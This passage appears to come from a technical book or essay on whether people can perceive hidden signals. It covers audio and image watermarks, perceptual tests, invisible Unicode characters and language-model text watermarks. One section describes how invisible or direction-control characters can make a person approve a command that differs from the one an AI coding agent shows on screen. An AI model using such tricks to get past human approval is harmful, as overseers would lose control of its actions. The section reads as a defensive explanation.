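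Johnston used the same calculation to define *perceptual entropy*, the smallest average number of bits per sample that can represent a sound without an audible difference, if the model of hearing is right. In simplified form, for components with power *P* and masked threshold *T*, it is

PE = average of max(0, ½ log₂(P / T))

The tone in band 9 is 23.5 decibels above its threshold, so P/T is 224 and the formula gives 3.9 bits, which rounds to the same four bits as before. Johnston estimated about 2.1 bits per sample for a wide range of music. By that measure, about 14 of the 16 bits in each sample on a compact disc describe differences that nobody would hear. A hidden signal can't use all of those bits, and working out how many bits per second it could carry takes a separate calculation.

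### Watermarks trained to stay under the mask

An audio coder computes a threshold of audibility and keeps its noise below it. Most learned watermarking methods don't compute a threshold. Their designers instead train a neural network with a penalty for marks that are likely to be audible, hoping it will learn to make inaudible ones.

AudioSeal is a speech watermark from Meta, which San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) describe in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*. A generator network takes in speech and produces a faint waveform to add to it. A detector network estimates, for every one of the 16,000 samples in a second, how likely it is that the mark is present. Training adjusts both to reduce a weighted sum of penalties. Two of these concern the detector: getting the mark's location wrong (weight 10) and misreading an optional 16-bit payload (weight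 1). The other four concern the listener:

- the overall size of the added waveform (0.1)
- changes to the spectrum, on a scale spaced roughly like musical pitch (2)
- any difference that a third network can use to tell marked speech from unmarked (4)
- the loudness of the mark compared with the speech around it (10)

Only the loudness penalty uses masking. It divides the sound into patches, each covering one frequency band for a short time, and subtracts the loudness of the speech in each patch from the loudness of the mark. It then averages these differences, giving nearly all the weight to the patches where the mark is loudest relative to the speech. A plain average would let the network make up for one audible patch by making the mark needlessly quiet in others.

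Liu and colleagues, who developed XAttnMark at Dolby and Lehigh University, object that this approach treats each patch in isolation, although a loud patch also hides sounds in neighbouring patches. Their penalty first finds the strongest patches in each frequency band. They treat each one as masking sounds from 20 milliseconds before it to 200 milliseconds after it, over a frequency range that widens with the critical band at higher frequencies. The masking fades with distance, more slowly towards higher frequencies and later times. Where the masking is stronger than the sound already in a patch, training penalises the network less for changing that patch.

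This is much closer to what a coder does, but it lacks Johnston's margins. The formula doesn't distinguish tones from noise, so it can treat a mark as equally well hidden under a flute and a cymbal. Removing the penalty lowered the score from 4.43 to 4.25 on PESQ, a program that estimates how listeners would rate speech quality, with a maximum of about 4.5.

Sony's *SilentCipher* (Singh, Takahashi and colleagues, 2024) uses fixed limits instead of penalties. The first sets the total energy of the mark, which was about 47 decibels below the recording in their tests. Under the second, the mark can only weaken the sound in each narrow slice of the spectrum at each moment, and can't remove more than is there, so an empty slice gets no mark. Singh and colleagues took this idea from research on masking, but it isn't a masked threshold either. The second limit alone would let the mark be as strong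 as the sound in the same slice, but a tone hides noise only if the noise is more than 20 decibels weaker.

It still worked well in their tests. When they removed the rule that the mark may only weaken existing sound, the mark's total energy barely changed, but their listeners went from never hearing it on difficult recordings to always hearing it. A comparison between AudioSeal and WavMark, an earlier learned watermark, also suggests that audibility depends on more than a mark's strength. AudioSeal's mark was about 12 decibels stronger, or 17 times the power, yet listeners gave it the higher average rating, although the margins of error overlapped. AudioSeal puts most of its mark at the lower frequencies where speech is strongest, while WavMark puts more of its mark at higher frequencies.

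### Where there is little to hide behind

A watermark 50 decibels below conversation is at about 10 decibels, too quiet to hear during speech. In a pause, speech hides it only for a fifth of a second after the last word and a fiftieth of a second before the next. For the rest of the pause, 10 decibels is above the threshold of hearing in quiet for most of the frequencies that speech uses. Ordinary room noise would probably still hide the watermark, but a listener wearing good headphones might hear it. Listeners can also turn up the volume, and whoever embeds the watermark can't know how loudly they will play the file. Higher volume makes little difference during speech, because the speech gets louder too, but it can raise the watermark above the threshold in a pause.

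The simplest remedy is to leave pauses unmarked. The phone app that Hao and colleagues built adds no mark when the signal's average strength falls below 5 percent of the maximum, partly to save computing. Some soft syllables may also fall below that threshold and go unmarked. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to put the mark where there is a voice. Without that part of the training, predicted speech quality on PESQ dropped from 3.03 to 1.89, and the decoder made more mistakes.

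Even continuous speech has many gaps in its spectrum, because a vowel's energy is concentrated in a few narrow peaks and a single voice has no accompaniment to fill the gaps between them. Karlheinz Brandenburg, one of the developers of MP3, used Suzanne Vega's unaccompanied song "Tom's Diner" to tune the format because early versions that worked acceptably on other music worked poorly on her voice.

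Old recordings, telephone calls and muffled voices may contain almost nothing above a certain frequency, so a mark placed there is hidden only by the slight masking that spreads up from lower frequencies. Singh and colleagues looked for such cases by selecting recordings with a stretch of more than a second in which over 90 percent of the energy lay in the lower half of the spectrum. These made up 19 percent of their test material, which included speech, singing, music and soap operas.

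In one listening test, professional audio engineers compared pairs of clips, one original and one watermarked, and said whether they could hear a difference. A few pairs were instead identical or obviously different, to check the engineers' judgment. The results exclude engineers who got those wrong, leaving 12 who had judged about 25 pairs each. On recordings with energy across the whole spectrum, they heard none of the four watermarks. On muffled recordings, they always heard two learned watermarks, WavMark and RobustDNN, but never heard SilentCipher or AudioWMark, an older kind of program with hand-written rules.

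The evidence that engineers could hear WavMark's mark is stronger than the evidence that they could not hear SilentCipher's. They said "yes" to every muffled clip with WavMark, and had shown that they would say "no" to identical pairs, so WavMark's mark was plainly audible. A "no" is weaker evidence because it also depends on how cautious the engineer is, and each result was based on few judgements. The 95 percent confidence interval for SilentCipher includes the possibility that engineers hear the mark about one time in eight.

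Still, this is the most demanding of the published tests discussed here in its choice of listeners and recordings, and both affect the result. Training helps, as it did in the experiments Reiss reviewed, and someone who has learned what pre-echo sounds like will notice it in files that sound fine to everyone else. If Singh and colleagues had tested only the other 81 percent of their recordings, they would have concluded that WavMark was inaudible.

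### Ratings and forced choices

Most tests of audio watermarks measure how good the clips sound. The most common format is MUSHRA, in which listeners hear a labelled original and then score several other versions from 0 to 100. One of these versions is an unlabelled copy of the original, and another is a deliberately bad one called the anchor.

San Roman and colleagues ran such a test online with 100 ten-second speech clips, each rated by at least 20 people. AudioSeal scored 77.1 ± 6.4 and WavMark 71.5 ± 7.2, but the hidden copy of the original scored only 80.5. Anyone who recognised the copy as identical to the labelled original had no reason to score it below 100, so many participants must have failed to recognise it or used the scale differently. The screening would not have caught this, because it only required participants to rate the anchor, speech compressed to 1.5 kilobits per second,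 lowest at least 80 percent of the time. The scores are therefore consistent with AudioSeal's mark being inaudible, but also with quite a few people hearing it.

Liu and colleagues screened listeners more strictly. They played eight clips of speech and music to 16 people and dropped anyone who missed the hidden original more than twice, which left 12. The original scored about 95 and the anchor about 25. Among the watermarked versions, the hand-written AudioWMark did best at 94, followed by XAttnMark and AudioSeal at about 91 and WavMark at 88. AudioWMark also did well with Sony's engineers, so a learned watermark isn't automatically harder to hear. With 12 listeners, the four-point gap between the original and XAttnMark or AudioSeal could be chance, but it isn't good evidence that nobody heard the watermarks.

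A deeper problem than small samples is that a rating measures preference, and someone can hear a difference but like both versions equally. MUSHRA is also meant for systems of "intermediate quality", according to the title of the international standard that defines it, and a separate standard covers very small impairments. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, had 26 people compare marked clips with originals over headphones, on a scale from −3 to 3. AudioSeal averaged −0.14 and WavMark −0.29, both with margins of error of more than 0.4, so neither was reliably worse than the original. One of Juvela's own marked versions averaged 0.23 *better* than the original. That could be chance too, but if a mark did improve the sound, it would count as a success in this test even though people had noticed it. Hao and colleagues asked eight people to rate how noticeable any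 artefacts were, which is the right question, but the answers still depend on what each person thinks is worth mentioning.

A forced-choice test avoids both problems. In ABX, the usual version for audio, the listener hears two clips, A and B, one of them marked. The listener then hears X, a copy of one of the two, and has to say which one it matches. *Hide and Speak* (2019), a study of steganography in speech, collected 1,000 such answers online, 20 for each of 50 clips. People were right 51.2 percent of the time, and the study concluded that the changes were "not detectable by the human ear".

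That conclusion is too strong, because ABX is a hard task. The listener has to work out from two noisy impressions how A and B differ, then match a third noisy impression to one of them. Under the standard model, a listener with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 gets only 60 percent right in ABX, but 76 percent when picking the marked item out of two. The 95 percent confidence interval in *Hide and Speak* runs from about 48 to 54 percent. Its upper end corresponds to a d′ of about 0.64, and a listener with that sensitivity would pick the marked clip out of a pair 67 percent of the time. The study's two speech collections also gave different results, 48.8 and 53.6 percent. Each had 500 answers, so the second result is compatible with a true rate of 58 percent.

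Li and colleagues also used ABX, with 20 listeners and 10 clips for each watermark. Scores were near 50 percent for their own watermark, AudioSeal and WavMark, even though theirs changes the speech much more. The change it makes is only 12 decibels quieter than the speech, compared with 28 for AudioSeal. They shape the watermark to resemble speech, so listeners may hear it as part of the voice. But 200 answers leave a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which is large for an ABX test.

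A better test would let people hear labelled examples first, so that they know what to listen for, and then have them pick the marked clip out of a pair. It would include muffled recordings, solo voices and long pauses, and report each listener's score as well as the average. The researchers would also decide beforehand what detection rate they wanted to rule out. The 2026 human study of *TextSeal*, a watermark for text, set a similar limit in advance on how far readers' preferences could lean towards marked or unmarked text, and tested whether the real difference was smaller. The same statistics apply to detection. If people are guessing, about 620 independent answers give a good chance of ruling out a detection rate of 55 percent. *Hide and Speak* collected more answers than that in 2019.

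## Image changes the eye does not register

Sight has the same kinds of limits as hearing. People miss patterns that are too faint or too fine, and a busy background can hide one that would be obvious on a plain background. But viewers have more control than listeners, because they can enlarge a suspicious picture or move closer to it. A claim that people cannot see a signal therefore has to allow for what they might do to see it.

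### Faint patterns

Vision scientists measure faintness as contrast. For a pattern of light and dark stripes, contrast is the difference in luminance between the lightest and darkest parts divided by the sum of their luminances. Pure black and white stripes have a contrast of 100 percent, and plain grey has none. *Contrast sensitivity* is 1 divided by the lowest contrast a person can see, so somebody who can just see stripes at 0.5 percent contrast has a sensitivity of 200.

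Sensitivity depends heavily on the width of the stripes, which researchers give in cycles per degree. A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, and a cycle is one light stripe plus one dark one. In good light, people are most sensitive at about 2 to 5 cycles per degree, where they can see stripes with as little as half a percent of contrast. They need far more contrast to see finer stripes. They also need more to see very broad ones, which is why a slow change in brightness across a wall often goes unnoticed.

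Even the smallest change in pixel value that an ordinary image file can store is sometimes visible. On a standard screen, stripes that alternate between pixel values 128 and 129 have a contrast of about 0.8 percent. A person with good eyesight can see them on a plain background when the stripes are at the most visible width.

The eye also adjusts to the general level of light, which is called luminance adaptation. The visibility of a change then depends roughly on its size relative to the surrounding brightness, as in Weber's law. Screens partly allow for this by using smaller steps of light for darker pixels. The step from pixel value 5 to 6 adds only about a twelfth as much light as the step from 128 to 129. But an eye adapted to a bright screen can't distinguish all of these small steps in dark areas. Light scattered inside the eye from bright parts of the picture and room light reflected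 off the screen make them harder to see. Dark areas can therefore hide larger changes in pixel value than mid-grey areas can.

*ColorVideoVDP* (Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that predicts which differences between two images or videos people will see. The user has to enter the screen's size, resolution and peak brightness, the viewing distance and the light in the room, because the same file can look clean on one screen and patterned on another. The program's model of contrast sensitivity, fitted to 19 sets of measurements, accounts for stripe width, brightness, colour and flicker. The colour-difference formula ΔE, which failed to predict that people would notice the dimming lamp, does not account for flicker.

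### Fine detail and the zoom button

The history of the eye chart suggests that the limit of human vision is higher than the 60 pixels per degree display makers have often assumed. That figure matches the strokes of the letters on the chart's 20/20 line, which are one sixtieth of a degree wide. The German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had measured a limit of one sixtieth of a degree for a full cycle of wire and gap, but the chart's designer applied it to a single stroke.

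Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024) measured the limit directly in *Resolution Limit of the Eye*, a study from Cambridge and Meta that *Nature Communications* published in 2025. A screen can show patterns only at its own resolution or a whole-number fraction of it, and resampling a picture to a resolution in between changes its content. The team avoided this problem by mounting a 27-inch 4K monitor on a motorised track and moving it towards or away from the viewer. In each trial, the monitor showed very fine stripes in one of two intervals and nothing in the other, and the viewer had to say which interval had the stripes. A program chose the next resolution based on the answers so far.

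The average limit at the centre of gaze was 94 pixels per degree for black and white stripes, 89 for red and green, and 53 for yellow and violet. Some individuals reached 120, which matters because a hidden signal has to be invisible to the sharpest viewers as well as the average one. Twelve of the participants also judged when black and white text began to lose sharpness, and the limit was about the same. Ashraf and colleagues calculate that a 13-inch iPad Pro held 35 centimetres away shows 65 pixels per degree. Every trial was a forced choice, but there were only 18 observers, aged 13 to 46, most of them students or members of the laboratory, so the averages are weak evidence about older eyes.

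JPEG files and most video formats store colour at half the resolution of brightness. Ashraf and colleagues argue that their colour data support this for yellow and violet but not for red and green. However, they didn't adjust the red and green to look equally bright to each person, so some observers may have detected the stripes by a slight difference in brightness. The stripes also had nearly the strongest colour contrast the monitor could show, whereas photographs seldom contain strong contrast in very fine detail. Halving the colour resolution may well be harmless in most photographs but still visible around small red lettering.

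People's ability to see detail falls quickly away from the centre of gaze. Ten degrees out, which is about 11 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away, the resolution limit for black and white falls by a factor of 2.3, to about 41 pixels per degree. The colour limits fall by a factor of nearly 5, to about 18 for red and green and 11 for yellow and violet. A signal there stays hidden only while the viewer looks elsewhere, and people move their eyes about three times a second.

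Zooming defeats a resolution limit even at the centre of gaze. If *w* is the width of a pixel and *D* the viewing distance, then

pixels per degree = π / (360 · arctan(w / 2D))

with the arctangent in radians. On a 27-inch 4K monitor seen from 60 centimetres this comes to 67. Now suppose a watermark consists of stripes one pixel wide that alternate between the values 126 and 130, a contrast of about 3.4 percent. At 67 pixels per degree there are about 34 cycles per degree. In the model that Ashraf and colleagues fitted, the logarithm of sensitivity falls in a straight line as the stripes get finer. If the line starts at a sensitivity of 200 and reaches 1 at their measured limit of 47 cycles per degree, a viewer needs about 22 percent contrast to see stripes this fine, and the watermark is well hidden.

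If the viewer enlarges the picture four times, the pattern has only about 8 cycles per degree, and the threshold drops to 1.3 percent. The same watermark is now more than twice as strong as it needs to be for someone to see it. This assumes the program enlarges pixels as plain blocks, since smoothing them would blur the stripes away. Zooming out can also reveal a signal, because it turns a broad pattern into a narrower one that the eye sees better.

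Beyond the measured limit, there is also a physical one. Light spreads out as it passes through the pupil, and with a pupil 3 millimetres wide, this removes all detail finer than about 190 pixels per degree. The light on the retina is then the same with or without a pattern that fine. This proves that the viewer cannot see the pattern, but only at a given distance and magnification, both of which the viewer can change.

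### Texture as cover

A faint pattern that a viewer may find by zooming in on a plain sky can stay hidden in a photograph of gravel at any magnification. This is *contrast masking*, the visual counterpart of one sound hiding another. The visual system analyses stripes of different widths and orientations separately, and strong detail makes a small addition harder to notice when the two are similar in width and orientation.

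ColorVideoVDP calculates the effect separately for each band at each point. It multiplies the contrast in both versions of the picture by the eye's sensitivity to that band, which gives the values C₁ and C₂. The visible difference is then

D = |C₁ − C₂|^p / (1 + M)

where *p* is a constant and *M* is the amount of masking from nearby detail. In a plain area *M* is 0 and the difference counts in full. If gravel raises *M* to 9, the difference counts for a tenth as much. To find *M*, the program uses whichever of the two versions has less contrast at each point. Otherwise a strong pattern added to a plain wall would count as cover for itself.

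Colour patterns can mask brightness patterns, but brightness patterns hardly mask colour patterns and can even make them easier to see. Mantiuk and colleagues illustrate this by adding light-dark, red-green and yellow-violet stripes to a photograph. All three are equally visible on a plain grey bar, but in a textured part of the photograph the red-green stripes stand out more than the light-dark ones. Texture therefore does much less to hide a watermark placed in a picture's colours, even though people see less fine detail in colour.

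The program leaves out orientation to save computing time. Masking is strongest when the added pattern runs in the same direction as the stripes in the image, so a vertical pattern laid over horizontal blinds may be easier to see than the formula predicts.

### Different pictures that look the same

Colour metamers, lights that look the same although their wavelengths differ, show how much the eye discards. Suppose we measure a light's power at 31 wavelengths, from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of 10. Each of the three types of cone multiplies those measurements by its own sensitivities and adds up the results, so the eye reduces these 31 numbers to three. Any change to the light that leaves the three sums the same is invisible, and there are 28 independent ways to make such a change. Screens rely on this. For example, a monitor mixes red and green light to make a yellow that looks the same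 as the single-wavelength yellow of a sodium street lamp.

An exact match proves that a change is invisible because the cone responses are identical, but it is of little use for hiding data in an image file. A pixel has only three numbers, and once a program has allowed for the screen's brightness curve, a fixed 3-by-3 matrix, such as the one in ColorVideoVDP, converts them into the responses of the three cones. The matrix has an inverse, so two different pixel values always produce different cone responses, even when the difference is far too small to notice. A watermark in a JPEG therefore has to rely on weaker kinds of proof that it is invisible. The lamp that Kawachi and colleagues built could come close to a true colour match because it controlled the mixture of wavelengths itself.

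Texture metamers are scrambled versions of a picture that keep the original's texture averages within windows that get larger farther from the centre of gaze. In 2011 the neuroscientists Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli used them to study V2, an early stage of visual processing in the brain. According to *The Visual N1 Is Sensitive to Deviations from Natural Texture Appearance*, people stopped seeing the differences when the windows were about the size of the regions that V2 cells respond to. The result suggested that the information V2 passes on consists of texture averages.

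The case for the model rests on a prediction that later experiments have called into question. In their main experiment, Freeman and Simoncelli had people compare two scrambled pictures, which is an easier test for a model to pass than comparing a scrambled picture with the original. Wallis and colleagues had people compare scrambled pictures with originals and found that content mattered more than window size.

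Broderick and colleagues defend the general approach. A model of this kind predicts that people will have to guess when all the averages match, but it doesn't predict how easily they will see a difference when some don't. In their data, picture content mainly affected how well people did once the differences were visible, and had much less effect on the window size at which people began to see them. Even if they are right, a texture metamer is indistinguishable from the original only while the viewer looks at one particular point.

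Some newer "metamers" are looser still. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) describes an image generator that works from sharp features at the centre of gaze and coarse features from the rest of the scene. Ten viewers saw an original followed by a second picture and said whether the two were the same. They accepted 54.5 percent of the generated pictures as the original, and 45.8 percent when the generator had only the coarse features. This shows how much of a scene people fail to retain between pictures, which matters to a moderator relying on memory, but it doesn't show that the pictures look alike. Calculating d′ would also require knowing how often the same viewers said "same" when the pictures were identical.

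### A budget for each pixel

Designers of watermarks put these limits together in a JND map, which estimates for every pixel how far its value can change before somebody notices. The usual starting point is a formula that Chou and Li published in 1995. For a pixel whose surroundings have an average brightness *B* from 0 to 255, the threshold in pixel steps is

T(B) = 17 (1 − √(B / 127)) + 3, if B is at most 127
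T(B) = 3 (B − 127) / 128 + 3, if B is higher

That gives 20 steps in black areas, 3 in mid-grey and 6 in white. A second term raises the threshold near strong edges or texture.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages*, use such a map in an image watermark they developed at Meta. They first train a network to write a 32-bit payload that survives editing, with no concern for how the result looks, and it looks bad. Then they multiply the mark at each pixel by the map and continue training until the decoder can read it again. If *x* is the original and *δ* is the network's pattern, with values between −1 and 1, the marked picture is

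x + α · JND(x) · δ

With α set to 2, the formula allows changes of up to twice the estimated threshold. The map raises the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) from about 25 decibels to about 38. At 38 decibels, the typical change is 3 steps.

Sander and colleagues found that the mark can still be visible as a regular, repeating pattern in large bright or textured areas, such as animal fur, where the map allows the most change. One explanation they suggest is that the map takes account of the picture but not of the mark. It gives every pixel its own allowance, as if viewers looked at pixels one at a time. But the eye combines evidence over an area, so a repeating pattern can be visible even when the change to each pixel is within its allowance. For example, a person can see the stripes between 128 and 129, although they are well within Chou and Li's allowance of 3 steps.

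Different maps also suit different pictures. Ahn, Ahn and colleagues add noise to artworks to stop image generators from copying an artist's style (*Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models*, 2024). They compared five maps, based on background brightness, contrast masking, contrast sensitivity and two measures of local complexity. The first two gave the best results on average, but some artworks did better with others, so their program learns a separate mixture for each picture. They also penalise changes that remain after blurring, because noise in a smooth area can be noticeable from a distance, while noise in a detailed area shows only up close.

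ColorVideoVDP can check the whole picture afterwards, since it compares the marked version with the original band by band and takes the pattern of the mark into account. Its main output is a score out of 10. A drop of one point means that 75 percent of people would choose the better version, so some people may still see a difference at 9.5. The program also maps the differences, but Mantiuk and colleagues didn't train it to locate them accurately, because nobody had collected the necessary data for video. It treats every part of the picture as if the viewer were looking directly at it, which is a sensible precaution for a watermark.

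### How often people spot small changes

The most direct evidence about small pixel changes comes from research on adversarial perturbations, which are changes calculated to make an image-recognition program or an image generator fail. Researchers describe their strength by the largest change to any colour value, as a fraction of 255. A limit of 8/255 is common, and papers often call such changes imperceptible. (Whether they can sway people's choices is a separate question.)

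In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 small photographs of birds, one at a time, asking whether each had been altered. Most people missed changes of 1/255 and 2/255. They identified altered photographs more than half the time at 4/255, and more than 80 percent of the time at 8/255.

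Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) got lower figures in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, although their task looks easier. They showed 26 volunteers original face photographs side by side with altered copies and asked which one was altered. The volunteers were right 35 percent of the time at 4/255, 60.8 percent at 8/255 and 88.3 percent at 16/255. The lower figures need explaining, because people normally do better when they have the original next to them.

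Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies counted. In the bird survey, four in five photographs were altered. Somebody who answered "altered" every time would have scored 100 percent at every strength, so the detection rates mean little without the false alarm rate. People who caught 80 percent of the altered photographs would have a d′ of 2.1 if they also flagged 10 percent of the clean ones, but 1.4 if they flagged 30 percent.

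The face study had the opposite problem. Volunteers could also answer that both pictures were the same, which was never correct, so a cautious person who faintly suspected one of the pictures might well have chosen that answer and been marked wrong.

Xu and colleagues treat 35 percent as chance because there were three possible answers. But people who saw no difference had no reason to choose among the three at random. They would score 0 if they always answered "the same" and 50 percent if they always guessed between the two pictures, so chance could be anywhere in between. A score of 35 percent at 4/255 is therefore consistent with people seeing the changes or with guessing. If 60 percent of the answers were "the same", 35 percent were right and 5 percent picked the wrong picture, then people who picked a picture were right seven times out of eight, and some of them could plainly see the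 changes. If 30 percent were "the same" and the rest were split evenly between the right and wrong pictures, people who picked one were guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite a Z-score of −0.39 as further evidence that people could not see the changes, but that is just the 35 percent converted by the z function.

Other differences between the tasks would have helped people in the bird survey. Participants saw labelled examples of weak and strong changes before they began. Each participant saw ten birds in five versions, one of them clean, and so could compare a photograph with others they remembered. The photographs were only 224 pixels wide. If participants' screens enlarged them, the noise became coarser and easier to see, while noise in the high-resolution faces would have been finer. The two studies also used different kinds of perturbation.

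Neither study supports calling a change of 8/255 imperceptible. At 4/255, some people notice the change under some conditions, and at 1/255 and 2/255, most people miss it in an ordinary photograph. Sander and colleagues typically change pixel values by 3/255, which is within this range, so whether anyone sees their watermark depends largely on where in the picture the changes are.

### How Google tests SynthID

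Google's SynthID has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Its developers formally limit how visible a mark can be with ε, the maximum perceptual distance *d(x, f(x))* between a picture and its marked copy. A larger ε makes the mark easier to read after editing and leaves room for a bigger payload, but also makes the mark more visible. The limit guarantees invisibility only if *d* measures what people see, and Gowal and colleagues don't trust any existing formula to do that. They use simple measures of pixel error and structure "with extreme caution" to compare versions of SynthID, and rely on people to decide whether a mark is invisible.

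During development, team members tested the marks themselves. They looked at an original and its marked copy side by side, in random order, and tried to pick the marked one. The goal was a score of 50 percent, give or take 10, which is close to guessing. The test was hard to pass because they could zoom in, knew what the marks of earlier versions looked like, and deliberately included pictures that were difficult to mark. They later added an option to abstain, which makes the scores harder to interpret, as in the face study.

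A version could meet the target with a score of 60 percent even though its developers sometimes saw the mark. The sets of pictures were also fairly small. The procedure is a sensible way to reject bad versions quickly, but a passing score doesn't prove that nobody can see the mark.

For the final evaluation, Google used outside raters and an easier task. Each rater saw one picture, marked or unmarked, and looked for "artifacts", or visible flaws. Gowal and colleagues argue that this is closer to real life, where people rarely have the original. They first showed the raters examples of flaws from both watermarks and image generators. They also included ten pictures with obvious flaws and discarded the ratings of anyone who caught fewer than 70 percent of them. The test used 1,000 images in 25 categories from Google's generator Imagen, each shown with and without a watermark. For each watermark,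 they collected 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones.

If raters find flaws in 20 percent of the unmarked pictures and 25 percent of the marked ones, the mark has added visible flaws to at least 5 percent of them. Gowal and colleagues call a mark invisible if the two rates don't differ significantly. With 5,000 ratings of each kind, the margin of error is between one and two percentage points, so a mark that spoiled one picture in a hundred, or 100 million in ten billion, could easily pass. Nothing suggests that SynthID's rate is that high, but a test of this size couldn't rule it out.

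Compared with other watermarks, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners added the fewest visible flaws. VideoSeal 1.0, InvisMark and Watermark Anything came next, and StegaStamp, an older watermark that survives many kinds of editing, added the most. Gowal and colleagues say in a footnote that trained raters who saw the original and marked pictures side by side could identify the marked one for every method except SynthID. This is stronger evidence than the ratings, but the researchers give no figures for it.

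Google ran this comparison, and the conditions may have favoured its own system. The pictures were 1,536 pixels wide, but most of the competing marks were designed for pictures 256 pixels wide, so the researchers had to stretch those marks to six times their original width. On the 4K monitor in the earlier example, stripes one pixel wide in the original mark would then have about 6 cycles per degree, close to where the eye is most sensitive. SynthID's mark is designed for 512 pixels and needed only half as much stretching, so its stripes would have about 11 cycles per degree. Stretching can't fully explain the ranking, because StegaStamp is designed for 400 pixels and still did worst. But the ranking might be different for small pictures.

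The comparison also shows why the team doesn't trust automatic measures. TrustMark-Q and an early version of VideoSeal scored well on these measures but badly with the raters. Gowal and colleagues found that the measures often agree with people overall but miss obvious flaws, particularly small ones. Like PSNR, most reduce the whole picture to one number, which a conspicuous smudge in one corner hardly changes. Designers have also developed them mostly on ordinary photographs, which have plenty of texture.

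People also ask image generators for logos in two or three flat colours, pixel art, sparse line drawings, soft gradients and black-and-white photographs. Flat colour has no texture to hide a mark, and the eye is best at seeing one extra step in a smooth gradient. Black-and-white photographs have plenty of texture, but it hardly hides colour, so a mark that adds even a faint tint may show. Viewers also know that these photographs should have no colour, so a tint looks wrong even without the original for comparison.

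Gowal and colleagues included many nearly uniform images in their tests, which made the tests stricter than ordinary photographs would have. A weaker watermark is harder to see in these images, but later editing can destroy it more easily. Another option they describe is to leave such images unmarked. This avoids visible flaws, but a later check will find no watermark even if a Google model made the image.

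## Text: invisible characters and choices of wording

Research on masking does not carry over to text. Printed letters are easy to see, and the letters around them don't hide them from a reader. Changing a single letter can turn "now" into "not", and a reader will notice. A hidden signal in text therefore has to be either in differences between character codes that the screen doesn't show, or in the choice between wordings that a reader would find equally natural.

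### Different codes, same pixels

Computers store text as code numbers, mostly under a standard called Unicode, and a program draws a shape for each number. The English letter "a" has the number 97, and a Russian letter that looks the same in most fonts has the number 1072. Other numbers have no visible shape. One of them keeps two neighbouring letters from joining, which Persian spelling sometimes needs.

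Two files that differ only in invisible characters can produce identical pixels on screen. When they do, a reader cannot see the difference, but this is proven only for the program and font that drew the text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 Unicode control and formatting characters in a terminal window, a text document and a plain data file. Of these characters, 130 left no visible trace, but some of them may produce odd gaps or symbols in other browsers and editors.

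*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) lists four kinds of deceptive character: look-alike letters, invisible characters, backspaces that delete other characters from the display, and controls that change the reading direction. Direction controls exist because Arabic and Hebrew are written from right to left. In a computer program, they can make code appear on screen in a different order from the code the machine will run. Security researchers Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson named this problem Trojan Source. Most compilers, the programs that translate source code for the machine, accept direction controls inside comments and quoted text.

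Invisible characters matter for AI systems that write code and ask a person to approve risky commands. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that the person may approve a different command from the one on the screen. Reading more carefully doesn't help, because the screen doesn't show the actual command.

A short program can reveal these characters by printing the code number of every character in a text, which makes a Russian letter in the middle of an English word easy to spot. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, publishes lists of look-alikes to help with this. It is harder to decide which unusual characters are legitimate, since Persian text and some emoji need invisible ones. In 2025 people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output and suspected they were a secret mark. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary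 and Ayday, 2026), OpenAI said they were a byproduct of training.

### Choosing words with a key

A signal in the choice of wording is much harder to find, because every character is ordinary. In November 2022, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist spending a year at OpenAI, explained how to make one in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He proposed leaving the model's probabilities unchanged and replacing the source of randomness that the software uses to draw each token.

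The replacement is a *pseudorandom function*, which turns a secret key and the last few tokens into numbers. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and tokens always produce the same ones.

Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and gives the next word a 60 percent chance of being "overcast" and a 40 percent chance of being "grey". The function gives each candidate a number *r* between 0 and 1. The software then picks the candidate with the largest value of

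r^(1/p)

where *p* is its probability. (This is the rule as Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, write it.) If *r* is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey", the values are 0.31 and 0.41, so the software writes "grey". Over many different contexts, "overcast" still wins exactly 60 percent of the time.

The signal is that the winning token tends to have a high *r*. A detector with the key recomputes *r* for every token in a text and adds up −ln(1 − r), which averages 1 per token in unmarked text. In marked text, the average is 1.5 where the model was choosing between two equally likely tokens. The detector doesn't need the model or the prompt. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal in OpenAI's prototype.

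(OpenAI could instead have kept a database of everything its models wrote and searched it later. Aaronson thought that this raised serious privacy concerns. It would also have trouble separating text that only the model would write from text that anyone might, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.)

OpenAI never deployed the method. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson recalls that the company worried, among other things, that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor.

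### Counting matches

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses the key to pick a random set of "green" tokens before each word and makes the model somewhat more likely to choose from that set. The detector then counts the green tokens. Unlike Aaronson's method, this changes the model's probabilities.

Suppose half of the candidates are green, so that an unmarked text matches the key in about half of its free choices. If *k* of *n* choices match, the number of standard deviations above chance is

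z = (k − n/2) / (√n / 2)

If 60 percent of the choices match, then 100 choices give z = 10/5 = 2.0, and 1,000 choices give z = 100/15.8 = 6.3. About 3 percent of unmarked texts would have at least 60 matches out of 100 by chance, which is too many for a university that checks thousands of essays. Fewer than one in a billion would have at least 600 out of 1,000.

Even a reader who remembered every word could not do this count without the key, because only the key shows which of two words was the match.

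### The tournament in SynthID-Text

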